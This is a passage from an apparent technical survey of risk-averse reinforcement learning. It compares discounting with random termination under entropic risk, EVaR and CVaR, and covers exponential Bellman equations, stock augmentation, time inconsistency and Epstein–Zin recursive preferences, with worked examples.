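Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show the difference with a decision process that has one nonterminal state and one action. In the discounted version, the agent stays in that state forever, receives a reward of −0.2 per step and discounts by 0.9. In the terminating version, it stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to a final state that gives no reward. The two versions have equal value when β = 0. As β rises, the value of the terminating version falls while that of the discounted version stays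 the same.

They conclude that discounting and random termination, which are usually equivalent, are not equivalent under risk-averse objectives, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They therefore call it inappropriate to model random termination with a discount factor under such objectives. They prove that the two values differ for at least one process, policy and β, which is enough to refute a general equivalence. The example has only one action, so it cannot show a change in behaviour, but the choice between the 8 and the stream does.

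Because the rewards in this example are negative, the entropic value can also become infinitely bad. If the first step always takes place, as in the running example, the average of e^(−βX) is a geometric series with ratio 0.9e^(0.2β). Each additional step makes a session 10% less likely but multiplies its e^(−βX) by e^(0.2β). The series has a finite sum only if 0.9e^(0.2β) is below 1, so β must be below log(1/0.9)/0.2, or about 0.53. Su and colleagues' proof also allows sessions that end before the first reward, but the limit on β is the same.

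| β | Value of discounted return | Value of total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −2.21 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −2.68 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −6.06 |
| 0.52 | −2 | −8.47 |
| 0.53 or more | −2 | −∞ |

This problem does not arise with positive rewards, because longer sessions then have higher returns and e^(−βX) shrinks as the session goes on. When rewards are negative, longer sessions have lower returns, and session length has no upper limit. The asymmetry is large even when both values are finite. At β = 0.1, the running example has an entropic value of 7.19, which is 2.8 below its mean. If the reward per step is −1 instead of 1, the mean is −10 and the entropic value is about −30.3.

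For a constant cost per step, β times the cost must be below log(1/γ), which is about 0.105 when γ = 0.9. Doubling the cost therefore halves the range of β a designer can use.

With several states, a matrix replaces the ratio. Each entry is a transition probability multiplied by e^(−βr), where r is the reward on that transition. Su and colleagues prove that a fixed policy has a finite value only if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value. That eigenvalue measures how fast the contribution of long sessions grows or shrinks per step.

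A cap on session length makes the value finite again, but the cap then largely determines it. With the cost of 0.2 per step and β = 1, the entropic value is about −10.3 if sessions are capped at 100 steps and about −95.4 if they are capped at 1,000. The mean is close to −2 in both cases. The whole difference comes from the fewer than one in 37,000 sessions that would go beyond 100 steps. An engineer who saw only the finite value could easily miss that it depended on the cap.

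### Risk aversion that fades

Discounting also changes how cautious the agent is at different times. The entropic value of a discounted gamble γX with coefficient β is

−(1/β) log E[e^(−βγX)] = γ × ( −(1/(βγ)) log E[e^(−(βγ)X)] )

The expression in the large brackets is the entropic value of X itself with the smaller coefficient βγ. So discounting a gamble by one step multiplies both its value and the agent's risk aversion by γ. After t steps, the effective coefficient is βγᵗ.

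Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, build this into a Bellman equation. If V_β(s) is the best entropic value of the discounted return from state s, then

V_β(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log E[exp(−βγ V_βγ(s′))] }

The value on the right has the coefficient βγ, so to solve the equation the agent needs a separate value function for each of the coefficients β, βγ, βγ², and so on. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same shrinking coefficient in its planning method, which samples possible futures.

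With random ending and no time discount, the corresponding equation is

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log(1 − γ + γ E[exp(−βv(s′))]) }

Here γ is only a probability. The 1 − γ term accounts for sessions that end after the current step and earn nothing more, and β is the same on both sides of the equation. If the agent has both a continuation probability γ and a time preference δ, its risk-aversion coefficient at step t is βδᵗ, so only the time preference makes it less risk-averse over time.

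Fading risk aversion can reverse a decision. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between a sure 4.5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The gamble has a mean of 5 but an entropic value of only 3.8 at step 0. If the agent is averse to risk in its discounted return, its coefficient falls to about 0.039 by step 9, which raises the gamble's entropic value to 4.52. The agent therefore takes the sure amount at steps 0 to 8 and gambles from then on, though neither its situation nor the offer has changed. An agent averse to risk in its total return, with a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step, takes the sure amount every time.

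The first agent follows the plan that looked best at the start. If it reset its coefficient to 0.1 at each step, it would abandon that plan at step 9 and take the sure amount.

So under discounting, the best policy may have to depend on the time step. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the agent can always switch to one fixed rule after a finite number of steps. For any discount factor, some fixed rule is optimal both for a risk-neutral agent and for every sufficiently small amount of risk aversion. The agent's effective risk aversion at step t, βγᵗ, shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls within that range. Others had stated the result before, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of the original proof hard to verify and supplied a new one.

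An engineer who picks γ for numerical convenience also sets how fast the agent's risk aversion fades. With γ = 0.99, the effective risk-aversion coefficient halves about every 69 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value.

### How close the agent comes to neutrality

Moghimi and colleagues prove that this drift towards neutrality is not limited to exponential utility or to exponential discounting. Their result applies under three conditions:

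- The utility function is strictly increasing and smooth, with a positive slope and a bounded second derivative over the range of possible outcomes.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The discount weights fall to zero and have a finite sum.

Let D_t be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Future rewards can change the discounted return by at most a constant times D_t. For a smooth utility function, the linear part of the resulting change in utility shrinks in proportion to D_t, while the part due to curvature shrinks in proportion to D_t². Late in the session, D_t is small, so the curvature hardly matters and the agent ranks its actions almost as a risk-neutral agent would.

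CVaR does not meet the first condition, since it ignores every outcome above a threshold. Moghimi and colleagues note that an agent using it becomes indifferent between all its actions once it has collected so much reward that no remaining outcome could bring its total below the threshold.

For entropic risk, they also bound the cost of treating the agent as risk-neutral too early. Suppose it follows the best risk-averse plan until step T and then switches to a risk-neutral policy with a constant discount factor below 1. If rewards lie within a range of width Δ, and the discount weights after T follow that constant factor, the switch lowers the entropic value by at most

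βΔ²D_T² / 8

The bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how far the entropic value of a bounded quantity can fall below its mean. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, D_T is 10 × 0.9ᵀ. The loss from switching is then at most 1.25 at the start, 0.15 at step 10 and 0.02 at step 20. Moghimi and colleagues intend this scheme for analysis and do not recommend it as a practical algorithm.

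The result does not carry over to the total return of a session that ends at random. Every reward the agent collects before the session ends counts in full, so the weights are all 1 and their sum is infinite. Decisions at step 20 may matter little when the agent plans at the start, because it has only a 12% chance of getting there. But if it does get there, it faces the same uncertainty as at the beginning. In the running example, it still values the rest of the session at 7.19 and would give it up for a guaranteed 8.

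## Optimising the risk of the whole return

The usual way to find an agent's best policy is dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation backwards. It finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, keeping one value for each state. This assumes that the best action in a state does not depend on how much return the agent has already collected, which is false for most attitudes to risk.

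### A plan that backward reasoning misses

Suppose a session has two steps. First, a coin toss gives the agent a reward of 0 or 10. Then the agent chooses between a guaranteed 4 and an even chance of 0 or 12. It wants to maximise the 50% CVaR of its total return, which is the average of the worst half of outcomes.

| After a 0 | After a 10 | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
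| safe | safe | 4 or 14 | 4 |
| safe | gamble | 4 (half the time), 10 or 22 | 4 |
| gamble | gamble | 0, 10, 12 or 22 | 5 |
| gamble | safe | 0, 12 or 14 (half the time) | 6 |

The best plan is to gamble after a 0 and play safe after a 10. Under this plan, the sessions that start with a 0 make up the worst half, so only their average matters. The gamble has the higher average. After a 10, the gamble could leave the agent with a total of 10, which would lower the average of the worst half.

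Dynamic programming evaluates the second step alone. The worst half of the gamble is worth 0 and the safe option is worth 4, so it chooses the safe option in both cases and scores 4. Even the best rule that doesn't depend on the first reward scores only 5.

An agent with square-root utility has the same difficulty, as its earlier choice between a sure 3 and a gamble on 8 showed.

### The exponential Bellman equation

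Exponential utility avoids the problem because past reward multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same factor. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace work on the exponential criterion to a 1972 study by Howard and Matheson. Most later work on undiscounted total return required all rewards to have the same sign. Su and colleagues allow both signs, provided every policy eventually reaches the terminal state.

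Let v(s) be the entropic value, with coefficient β, of the reward still to come from state s. The terminal state gives no reward, so v(end) = 0. For a given action, the equation follows in four lines.

1. v(s) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(r + v(s′)))]. The certainty equivalent v(s′) can stand in for the whole gamble that follows s′. This works because entropic risk has the tower property: taking certainty equivalents in two stages gives the same answer as taking one over the whole gamble.
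2. Define w(s) = −exp(−βv(s)), which rises whenever v(s) rises. Substituting line 1 removes the logarithm and leaves w(s) = −E[exp(−βr) × exp(−βv(s′))].
3. The second factor is −w(s′), so w(s) = E[exp(−βr) w(s′)].
4. In the terminal state, w(end) = −exp(0) = −1. Separating that state from the others gives

w(s) = Σ p(s′|s, a) e^(−βr) w(s′) − p(end|s, a) e^(−βr)

where the sum runs over the non-terminal states. The agent picks the action with the largest right-hand side. For a fixed policy, the equation is linear in w, like the ordinary Bellman equation, and the chance of ending appears only in the last term.

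Exponential value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly. In the running example with β = 0.1, each round replaces w with 0.814w − 0.0905. Starting from w = 0, the estimated value of the session is 24.0 after one round, 8.56 after ten and 7.21 after thirty. Starting from w = −1, which is equivalent to capping the session's length at the number of rounds, the estimates after the same numbers of rounds are 1, 5.92 and 7.16. Both sequences converge to the exact value, 7.19.

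The usual convergence proof does not apply, because a cost makes e^(−βr) larger than 1, so a round can enlarge an error. Su and colleagues squeeze the optimal values between two sequences much like the ones above. They prove that if the best achievable value is finite, one fixed rule from states to actions attains it. They also adapt linear programming and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. But policy iteration must start from a policy with a finite value, and they know of no practical way to find one.

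### Which objectives allow exact planning

Distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole probability distribution of future return for each state, rather than a single number, which might let dynamic programming handle other objectives. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which objectives such a method can optimise exactly.

Their setting has finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The method works backwards from the last step, and in each state picks the action whose return distribution scores highest on the objective. An objective qualifies if this method finds an optimal policy in every such decision process. They prove that, among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, only the mean and the exponential utilities qualify, along with any objective that ranks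 distributions in the same order as one of these.

The proof uses two properties that any qualifying objective must have.

- Independence: this is the earlier axiom about mixing a third gamble into two others. Without it, the best action in one state could depend on what happens in states that the agent did not reach.
- Translation: adding the same amount to two gambles must not reverse their order. Otherwise the best action could depend on past reward.

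Independence and continuity leave only expected utilities, and translation then eliminates every utility function except the linear and exponential ones.

CVaR satisfies translation, since adding 10 to every outcome raises it by 10, but it fails independence. In the two-step example, the safe option scores 4 and the gamble 0. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 14, the scores become 4 and 6, so the preference reverses. Square-root utility satisfies independence but not translation. The theorem does not cover medians and other quantiles, because they are not continuous in the required sense. Marthe and colleagues note that they also fail independence.

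The result is about finding the best policy, which is harder than evaluating a given one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a fixed policy's return exactly, but it cannot find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

A session with a fixed number of steps is a special case of a session that eventually terminates, so the failures also apply to the wider class. With discounting, the order of two gambles must stay the same under rescaling as well as translation. Exponential utility doesn't meet this requirement, so it drops off the list too. An agent with exponential utility can still plan exactly under discounting if it uses the shrinking coefficient described in the previous section.

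### Entropic value at risk

Entropic risk is easy to compute, but its coefficient β is hard to choose because its effect depends on the units of reward. In the running example with β = 0.1, doubling every reward raises the entropic value from 7.19 to about 11.7, well short of double. A designer may also find β = 0.1 harder to interpret than "the worst fifth of sessions".

Su and colleagues therefore recommend entropic value at risk (EVaR). It takes a risk level α between 0 and 1, and smaller values of α mean more caution:

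EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)] + (1/β) log α }

Here sup means the largest value, or the limit if no single β attains it. The first term is the entropic value, which falls as β rises. The second is negative and increases towards zero, so the best β balances the two. At α = 1, EVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent definition of EVaR. EVaR is the lowest mean that X could have under any distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one is at most −log α. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

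Doubling all rewards doubles EVaR, as it does CVaR. The two are fairly close in the running example, with EVaR somewhat more cautious at the same risk level:

| Risk level α | EVaR | β that attains it | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.29 | 0.07 | 7.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.35 | 3.43 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.3 | 1.55 |

EVaR also works better with costs, because any β that makes the entropic value minus infinity doesn't affect the supremum, which is determined by smaller values of β.

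To optimise EVaR, Su and colleagues solve the exponential Bellman equation for a grid of β values, add (1/β) log α to each optimal value, and keep the policy with the highest total. They show how to space the grid so that the policy's EVaR is within any chosen error of the optimum. Because the chosen policy is also optimal for entropic risk at one of these β values, it has the same simple form as other entropic-risk policies.

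How simple the policy can be depends on the risk measure and on how the end of an episode is treated. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, a time-dependent policy also depends on the step number, and a history-dependent policy may depend on what happened earlier. The table gives the simplest type of policy that is always sufficient for each objective, according to Su and colleagues.

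| Objective | Discounted return | Total return with random ending |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | stationary | stationary |
| Entropic risk | time-dependent | stationary |
| EVaR | time-dependent | stationary |
| CVaR | history-dependent | history-dependent |

Researchers have concluded that total return may be preferable to discounted return in many risk-averse problems. For entropic risk and EVaR, modelling termination explicitly, rather than through a discount factor, gives the right objective and a simpler policy. Optimising CVaR requires a policy with some memory with either approach.

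### A gambler with favourable odds

Su and colleagues test EVaR on a gambling game. The gambler starts with between 1 and 7 units of capital, each equally likely, and can bet any whole amount up to its current capital. A bet wins with probability 0.68. The game ends when the gambler quits, goes broke or reaches 7. The reward is the final capital, except that going broke gives a reward of −1. They computed the optimal policy for each of several risk levels and simulated 7,000 games with each policy.

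| Risk level α | Optimal policy | Final rewards in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | quit at once | spread evenly from 1 to 7 |
| 0.4 | bet 1 while holding more than 1, otherwise quit | 1 or 7 |
| 0.9 | make larger bets | −1 or 7 |

The translation property explains the abrupt change between the first two policies. For a gambler with entropic risk, a bet of 1 is better than quitting only if

0.68e^(−β) + 0.32e^β < 1

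which holds when β is below log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. Capital does not appear in this condition, so the gambler's answer is the same whether it holds 2 units or 6. Only a gambler with 1 unit faces a different bet, because losing would cost it 2 (from 1 to −1). The gambler at α = 0.4 stops there.

The standard formula for games of this kind gives that gambler about a 74% chance of reaching 7. Otherwise the gambler keeps 1, so its mean result is about 5.4. The gambler that always quits has a mean of 4. Its worst result is also 1, but it ends with 1 only one time in seven, while the gambler that bets does so about one time in four.

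The experiment shows how the policy changes with α, but it does not test random ending, because the gambler decides when to quit and no outside hazard stops the game.

These calculations assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Su, Hau and colleagues drop that assumption in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning* by using a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Ordinary Q-learning finds the mean of its sampled targets by moving its estimate q towards each target by a fraction of the error z, the target minus q.

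An entropic value can instead be found by minimising the average of a suitable loss function. One such update changes q in proportion to (1 − e^(−βz))/β. A sample below the estimate then lowers it by more than a sample equally far above would raise it. When β is close to 0, the update is almost the same as the ordinary one.

The algorithm provably converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the agent keeps visiting every state and action, and the errors stay within fixed bounds. The last condition matters because a large negative error makes the exponential grow extremely large. The demonstration uses cliff walking, a small grid problem in which the agent must avoid falling off an edge, with α set to 0.2 and 0.6. This test is too small to show how the method would behave with a neural network.

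### Giving the agent its running total

For other objectives, state augmentation lets the policy see what the agent has collected. The usual quantity is the stock, c, which starts at a value c₀ that the designer picks and then grows with each reward:

c′ = c + r

With a time discount δ, the update is c′ = (c + r)/δ. Dividing by δ puts past reward in the units of the current step, so the agent can add it directly to future reward. With or without discounting, the stock plus the remaining return equals the initial stock plus the whole return, except that discounting multiplies the total by a scale factor.

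In the two-step example, suppose the stock starts at −12 and the agent minimises its expected shortfall, the amount by which the stock ends below zero. After a first reward of 0, the stock is still −12. The safe 4 would leave a shortfall of 8, while the gamble would leave 12 or 0, an average of 6, so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 10, the stock is −2. The safe 4 would remove the shortfall, while the gamble would leave an average of 1, so the agent takes the safe 4. Reasoning backward now leads to this plan, which it did not do before.

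The −12 came from the standard formula for CVaR at level α, with the threshold z as the negative of the initial stock:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

For a fixed z, the second term is an expected utility, which dynamic programming can optimise once the state includes the stock. The designer then searches over z. In the example, setting the threshold z to 4, 8, 12 and 16 gives best values of 4, 4, 6 and 4, respectively.

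*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* combines the stock with stored distributions. The method has three steps.

1. For every pair of state and stock, store a probability distribution of the return still to come. Once the session has ended, this return is certainly 0.
2. For each action, look up the distribution stored for each possible next pair, add the reward r to it, and mix the results according to the transition probabilities.
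3. Add the current stock to each action's distribution, score the result with the objective, and store the distribution of the best action.

Repeating the last two steps at least as many times as the session has steps gives an optimal policy if the objective meets certain conditions. The objective must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy's return distribution scores at least as well as another's from every starting pair, it also does so when the starting pair is random. With a time discount, multiplying all outcomes by δ must not reverse the objective's ranking of two distributions. For endless discounted sessions, the guarantee also requires that small changes in the distribution never change the score disproportionately.

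| Objective | Fixed length, no discount | Fixed length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, expected shortfall (and so CVaR), expected distance from a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target, chance of exceeding a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Any other expected utility | yes | in some cases | in some cases |

CVaR qualifies only through expected shortfall and the search over thresholds, since as a direct objective it is not indifferent to mixtures.

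Maximising the chance that the return exceeds a target can fail when a session never ends. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait, and wants to maximise the chance that its discounted return is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers that chance, since the discounted reward will still be positive, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. If the session instead had a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step, each wait would cut the chance of getting the reward by a tenth, so the agent would take it at once.

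A session with a constant hazard and no time discount does not fit any column of the table exactly, because it has no maximum length. Capping the length solves this and has little effect on CVaR. In the running example, a cap of 100 steps lowers the mean by less than 0.0003 and the average of the worst tenth by at most ten times that. Capping is much safer here than under entropic risk in a session with negative rewards.

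The initial stock can also serve as an instruction. If an agent earns 1 per apple and tries to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible, an initial stock of −3 makes it collect three apples and −2 makes it collect two. The paper also describes a neural-network agent that uses this method to achieve various specific scores in the Atari game Pong, depending on the initial stock, after a single training run.

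### The price of the extra number

The stock multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about. If rewards are 0 or 1 and sessions last at most 100 steps, the stock can take 101 values from a given start, so 1,000 states become up to 101,000 pairs of state and stock. With fractional rewards the stock is effectively continuous, and the designer must round it or rely on a neural network to generalise. Hau and colleagues report that researchers have considered the approach inefficient for this reason, and Marthe and colleagues say it takes much more computation in practice.

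Storing distributions takes still more memory. The number of points in an exact distribution can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical methods keep a fixed number of points, N, and accept some error. For a fixed policy, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in CVaR at level α by H²Δ/(2Nα), where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of a single reward. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each. With 1,000 points and α = 0.1, the bound is 24.5, which is of little use when the total reward cannot exceed 70. The measured errors were several times smaller than the bound but, like the bound, grew with the square of the chain's length.

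Learning from samples is also difficult because, in the original formulation for CVaR, the agent finds out its shortfall only when the session ends, so it gets little feedback on individual actions. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that practitioners often use makeshift fixes, such as capping rewards or gradually changing the level of risk during training. For undiscounted total return, the utility increments described earlier are a simpler remedy and add up to the same objective. If rewards are never negative, the agent receives each reward in full until its total reaches the threshold and nothing after that.

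A popular alternative replaces the stock with a risk level, which is easier to divide into a grid because it always lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the method updates the risk level for the rest of the session. Hau and colleagues prove that for CVaR and EVaR this can give the wrong values and policies however fine the grid is, which contradicts optimality claims in several earlier papers. The method correctly evaluates the CVaR of a fixed policy, but optimisation can fail because it lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the risk is divided between states, when the agent actually has to choose them beforehand.

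A variant of the two-step example shows the error. A coin toss leads either to a sure 8 or to a choice between a safe 4 and an even chance of 0 or 12. The average of the worst half of outcomes is 4 whether the agent picks either option or randomises between them, but the risk-level method gives 5. Hau and colleagues say their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds that no single policy based on the changing risk level can be optimal for every initial risk level, so training one universal policy this way is flawed even with a better algorithm.

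### Plans the agent would later reject

A different objection to CVaR itself is that it is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best when its later steps arrive. In the two-step example, the best plan gambles after a first reward of 0. But if the agent gets the 0 and then recalculates CVaR for its remaining options, still at 50%, the gamble scores 0 and the safe option 4, so it now prefers to play safe. If it does, the CVaR over whole sessions is 4 instead of 6.

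Moghimi and colleagues give the standard reply. An objective for the whole return depends on the distribution of returns as seen from the start, so to serve that objective later, the agent must know how each decision would affect that original distribution. The stock supplies this information. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which optimises CVaR with rewards learned from human judgments, makes the same point formally. It shows that a policy that depends on the state and an updated balance corresponds to a policy on real histories that the agent can carry out, and that no randomised policy does better.

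The reply works because the threshold stays fixed during the session. An agent that starts with a stock of −12 and minimises expected shortfall is maximising an ordinary expected utility, so it has no reason to abandon its plan at the second step. The inconsistency returns only if someone resets the threshold partway through, as the agent did when it recalculated its CVaR.

Whether to reset the threshold depends on which risk the designer wants to limit. An operator who runs thousands of sessions and worries about the worst half of them should keep the original threshold, even though some agents will then gamble after a bad start. A patient whose treatment has begun badly may care little about how the plan performs across all patients, and may reasonably want the remaining risk judged afresh. Augmentation lets the agent carry out the original plan, but doesn't make that plan acceptable to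 someone who cares only about what happens from now on.

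## Recursive objectives: applying risk aversion at every step

A patient who wants to judge the remaining risk afresh after a bad start needs an objective that ignores past rewards. A recursive objective does this by valuing each step as its reward combined with a certainty equivalent of whatever comes next. The agent therefore doesn't have to track its running total, and a plan that is best at the start is still best at later steps. However, the value of a session usually no longer summarizes its total return. It can also depend on the value the designer assigns to having ended, and on how early the agent learns when the session will end.

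### The ending as one of the outcomes

Let r be the reward of the current step, D the terminal value and C any certainty equivalent. The recursion is

V(s) = r + C[ V(s′) with probability γ; D with probability 1−γ ]

and the agent picks the action with the largest right-hand side. If C is the mean and D is 0, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and a session in the running example has a value of 10. With entropic risk at β = 0.1, the equation becomes

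V = 1 − 10 log(0.9e^(−0.1V) + 0.1)

The solution is 7.19, which equals the entropic value of the total return because entropic risk has the tower property. Without discounting, the recursive and whole-return versions of entropic risk are therefore equivalent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that this holds for risk measures more generally, but the calculations below show that it fails for CVaR in the running example.

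Many recursive methods in the literature put the discount factor δ outside the certainty equivalent C, so that V(s) = r + δ C[V(s′)]. If a trainer sets δ = 0.9 to represent a 10% chance of ending at each step, C applies only to the state that follows if the episode continues. When that state is certain, C has no risk to act on. With a reward of 1 per step, V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10 under any risk measure. A recursive objective therefore accounts for aversion to the risk of an early end only if ending is one of the outcomes inside C.

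An outside factor is appropriate for time preference, and in that case the recursive form has an advantage over the discounted return because the agent's risk aversion does not fade. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example from Jaquette (1976). In every round, an agent chooses between a risky gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.25 per round, and β is 1. The recursive agent takes the safer gamble every time. An agent that applies entropic risk to the whole discounted return takes it only in the first round. By the second round, its effective coefficient has fallen to 0.25, which makes the risky gamble worth 1.52 and the safer one 1.26.

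### Separating risk from timing

Additive reward also prevents a designer from changing how much an agent dislikes risk without changing how much it dislikes an uneven stream of reward, a limitation economists noticed before computer scientists did. The agent whose reward is the square root of the number of tasks it finishes in a step prefers four tasks for certain to a coin toss between none and nine. With no risk at all, it also prefers four tasks in each of two steps (a total reward of 4) to none in the first and nine in the second (a total of 3). Both preferences come from the curve of the square root function.

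David Kreps and Evan Porteus separated the two in 1978. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes their recursion in a form equivalent to

V = u(r) + δ φ⁻¹( E[φ(V′)] )

where V′ is the value of the next step onwards. If the future is certain, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the formula reduces to u(r) + δV′. So u and δ alone rank streams that involve no risk, and φ matters only when there is a gamble. A more concave φ lowers the certainty equivalent and makes the agent more risk-averse, without changing how it trades reward now against reward later.

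Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's version of 1989, which is popular in finance, uses powers for both functions:

V^ρ = (1−δ) r^ρ + δ ( E[V′^α] )^(ρ/α)

Here α is an exponent, not the risk level of CVaR. The parameter ρ controls willingness to shift reward across time. When rewards are certain, an agent with ρ = 1 cares only about their discounted sum, and one with a lower ρ wants them to be more even over time. The usual measure of this willingness, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, is 1/(1−ρ). The parameter α controls risk aversion, which economists measure as 1−α. When α = ρ, the formula is equivalent to ordinary expected discounted utility. The weights 1−δ and δ put V in the same units as a single reward, so a guaranteed reward of 5 at every step has a value of 5.

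Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), which gives the entropic certainty equivalent with β = 1/θ, to study agents who distrust their own model of the world. Such an agent values the future exactly as if an opponent had chosen the probabilities to hurt it, subject to a penalty of θ per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. In the running example with β = 0.1, the opponent raises the hazard from 10% to about 18.6%, which is why this agent's effective discount factor was 0.814. The penalty adds back about 0.33 per step, so the agent's value is 1 + 0.814 × 7.19 + 0.33 ≈ 7.19.

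These forms also differ in whether they respect dominance. An agent respects dominance if, whenever it would prefer one uncertain stream to another however the uncertainty turned out, it also prefers that stream beforehand. *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave* (Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand, 2016) cites a proof that the Hansen–Sargent form is the only one in the Kreps–Porteus family that always respects dominance. An Epstein–Zin agent can violate it.

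### What an ended session is worth

Adding random ending to the Epstein–Zin formula gives

V^ρ = (1−δ) r^ρ + δ [ γV′^α + (1−γ)D^α ]^(ρ/α)

A programmer who sets D to 0 out of habit gets very different agents depending on the sign of α.

If α is positive, the D term vanishes and the formula becomes V^ρ = (1−δ)r^ρ + δγ^(ρ/α) V′^ρ. The agent then behaves as if its discount factor were δγ^(ρ/α). This factor equals the familiar δγ when α = ρ and shrinks as the agent becomes more risk-averse.

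If α is negative, 0^α is infinite, and so is the expression in square brackets for any hazard above zero. Raising that expression to the power 1/α makes the certainty equivalent of the future 0. If ρ is positive, the agent then values only the current step. If ρ is negative, V is 0 under every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A hazard of one in a million has the same effect as one in ten. Negative values of α are common in economics, since they correspond to risk aversion above 1. Bommier and colleagues, for instance, use a coefficient of 3, which means α = −2.

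To apply this to the running example, which has no time discount, we can set δ and ρ to 1 and drop the weight on the current reward, so that V is a plain sum again:

V = 1 + [ 0.9V^α + 0.1D^α ]^(1/α)

With α = 0.5 and D = 0, this becomes V = 1 + 0.81V, so V is about 5.3. The agent with square-root utility of total return valued the same session at 8.2, although both agents use the same curve. That agent counts the reward it has already collected, so being stopped after thirty steps leaves it with 30. The recursive agent values being stopped at 0 at every step, as if it had earned nothing so far.

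A positive D prevents the collapse, but we must then decide how large D should be. The next table gives the sure reward each agent would accept in place of the session. This reward is V − D because the agent gets D afterwards in either case.

| Terminal value D | Risk-neutral | Entropic, β = 0.1 | Power, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.19 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.19 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.19 | 6.47 |
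| 100 | 10 | 7.19 | 9.24 |

D is as harmless for the first two agents as it was in the ordinary Bellman equation, but for the third it determines how much an early end matters. Given a choice between a sure reward of 8 and the session, the third agent takes the 8 when D is 10 and the session when D is 100. Its effective risk aversion therefore depends on D, which many designers would not regard as a preference.

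Economists who model saving over a lifetime face the same choice, except that the episode ends with death. Bommier and colleagues argue that many studies with Epstein–Zin preferences have accidentally chosen badly. A common formula for the utility of consuming c in a year is c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), usually with σ above 1, which makes the utility of every year of life negative. Giving the dead a utility of 0 therefore ranks death above any possible life, even though 0 looks neutral. In the notation used here, ρ is negative and a utility of 0 corresponds to an infinite D.

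The error changes behaviour because a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes and prepares for them. It consumes more while young and saves less if early death is the bad outcome, but saves more if a long life is. Bommier and colleagues use this to explain why earlier work by Gomes and Michaelides found that risk aversion increases saving. In their own model, Bommier and colleagues include uncertain income, investment returns and length of life, and set the gap in utility between life and death to match how much people pay to reduce their risk of dying. They raised the Epstein–Zin coefficient of risk aversion from 2 to 3 and kept everything else the same.

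| At age 45 | Additive agent | Epstein–Zin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average savings | $100,000 | $58,500 |
| Value of a statistical life | $6.5 million | $12.8 million |

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which a person would give up money for a small reduction in the risk of death. The model was calibrated to match both figures for the additive agent, so only the changes are results. The paper is a preliminary draft, and several of its inputs, including the extra return on shares, are placeholders. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the direction follows from mortality being by far the largest risk in the model.

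The D in their calibration implies that being dead and leaving no bequest is as bad as living on about a tenth of the average wage. A designer of a reinforcement-learning agent could set D similarly, by asking what constant reward per step would be as good as having been stopped. But the power formula accepts only non-negative quantities, so if a task has penalties, the designer must first add a constant to every reward, and that constant changes the agent's risk aversion just as D does.

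### Nested CVaR

CVaR can also serve as the certainty equivalent at each step, which makes the objective a nested CVaR. Suppose the agent averages over the worst half of what could happen next, with D = 0. In the running example, the chance of ending is 0.1, so ending makes up a fifth of the worst half and continuing makes up the rest. Then V = 1 + 0.8V, and the session has a value of 5. A risk-neutral agent would assign the session the same value if the hazard were 20%.

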